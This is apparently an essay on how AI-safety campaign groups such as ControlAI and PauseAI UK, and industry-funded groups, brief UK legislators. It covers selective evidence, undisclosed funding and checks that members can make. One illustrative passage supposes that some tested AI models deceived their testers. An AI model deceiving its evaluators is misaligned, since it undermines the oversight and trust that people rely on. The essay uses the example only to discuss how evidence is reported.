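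Their main opponent, Leading the Future, names the donors to its super PAC, who include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But it also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accused Build American AI of promoting industry arguments through undisclosed advertisements by social media influencers. The press release cited an investigation in WIRED.

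### Whether a declared aim makes analysis unreliable

ControlAI knows before it writes a briefing that the briefing will favour a ban on superintelligence. If the group would recommend a ban whatever a new experiment found, its recommendation is no evidence about the result. Legislators can still learn from the briefing, because the experiment may be sound and they can read the results.

The larger problem is which experiments the group chooses to mention. Suppose researchers have tested 20 AI models and five of them deceived the testers. A campaigner describes only those five, while a company's lobbyist describes only the other 15. Both accounts are accurate, but a legislator who takes either as typical will think that all AI models deceive people or that none do, when a quarter of the models tested did.

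When a campaigner declares an aim, a legislator can better judge which evidence is likely to be missing. She can ask how many models the researchers tested, and she can assume that a campaigner who mentions five cases probably doesn't have 50. She gets no such warning from a group that hides its aim, or from an institute that seems neutral but studies only the questions its funders like.

ControlAI chooses its topics deliberately. To keep the group from drifting away from its purpose, Miotti and colleagues consider it a failure if their staff spend time pushing topics such as job losses or autonomous weapons, and they count a legislator's public declaration only if it mentions extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. The policy makes sense for a campaign, but it means a ControlAI briefing can't help a member decide how much attention extinction deserves compared with, say, fraud.

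In their funding appeal, Miotti and colleagues describe not building superintelligence as the only way to avoid extinction "on which experts can truly form a consensus". A footnote explains that some experts have ideas about how to build it safely. Most agree only that superintelligence won't kill anyone if nobody builds it. Experts can agree on that without supporting a ban, just as aviation experts would agree that nobody would die in a plane crash if nobody flew, though few of them want to ban flying. Readers who skip the footnote could easily think that experts had endorsed ControlAI's policy.

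Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. When ControlAI's X account misquoted Dario Amodei on the risk of extinction, anyone could find the mistake by looking up his words. The misquotation is also a reason to check the group's other quotations. But a briefing that omits something may still be accurate in every sentence. An MP could have checked each claim in PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind without learning of the 17-page document that the letter left out.

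Commitment to a cause also has advantages. PauseAI UK looked for faults in Google's safety reports and helped reveal how late the AI Security Institute had received one model. A neutral analyst with many other subjects to cover might never have looked. Courts rely on the same principle when they let each side argue its own case, but an MP who meets ControlAI privately usually hears only one side in that meeting.

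### Checks a legislator can make

A member can ask any organisation who its largest funders are, what share of the budget each provides and whether those funders have a financial interest in AI. Staff can normally answer in a minute. If they say the names are confidential, the member can still use the briefing, but she has good reason to check it more carefully and to avoid treating the group as a second opinion on anyone else's work.

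Every factual claim should come with a source and a date that the member's staff can look up. This would have caught most of the mistakes in the January debates, such as an old remark that a peer applied to the newest models. Staff with only half an hour should first check the numbers and quotations the member plans to say aloud.

Groups could also publish the standard version of the material they give legislators, including speech notes. ControlAI already describes its meetings in unusual detail and puts its draft laws online. Publishing the rest would let companies, academics and other campaigners correct errors before they reach Hansard. Groups could do this without naming the members who asked for help, so it would not break the confidentiality that Green-Lowe felt bound by. Technology companies should do the same, since their briefings are at least as influential and harder for outsiders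 to obtain.

Finally, she can ask the group what the best evidence against its position is and what would change its mind. An adviser who names a serious critic and explains the disagreement fairly has probably thought about the subject. One who can't name any opposing evidence either doesn't know the field or is hiding something. The member should then ask the parliamentary library or the critic the same question, because even an honest campaigner may not know what the other side considers its best argument.
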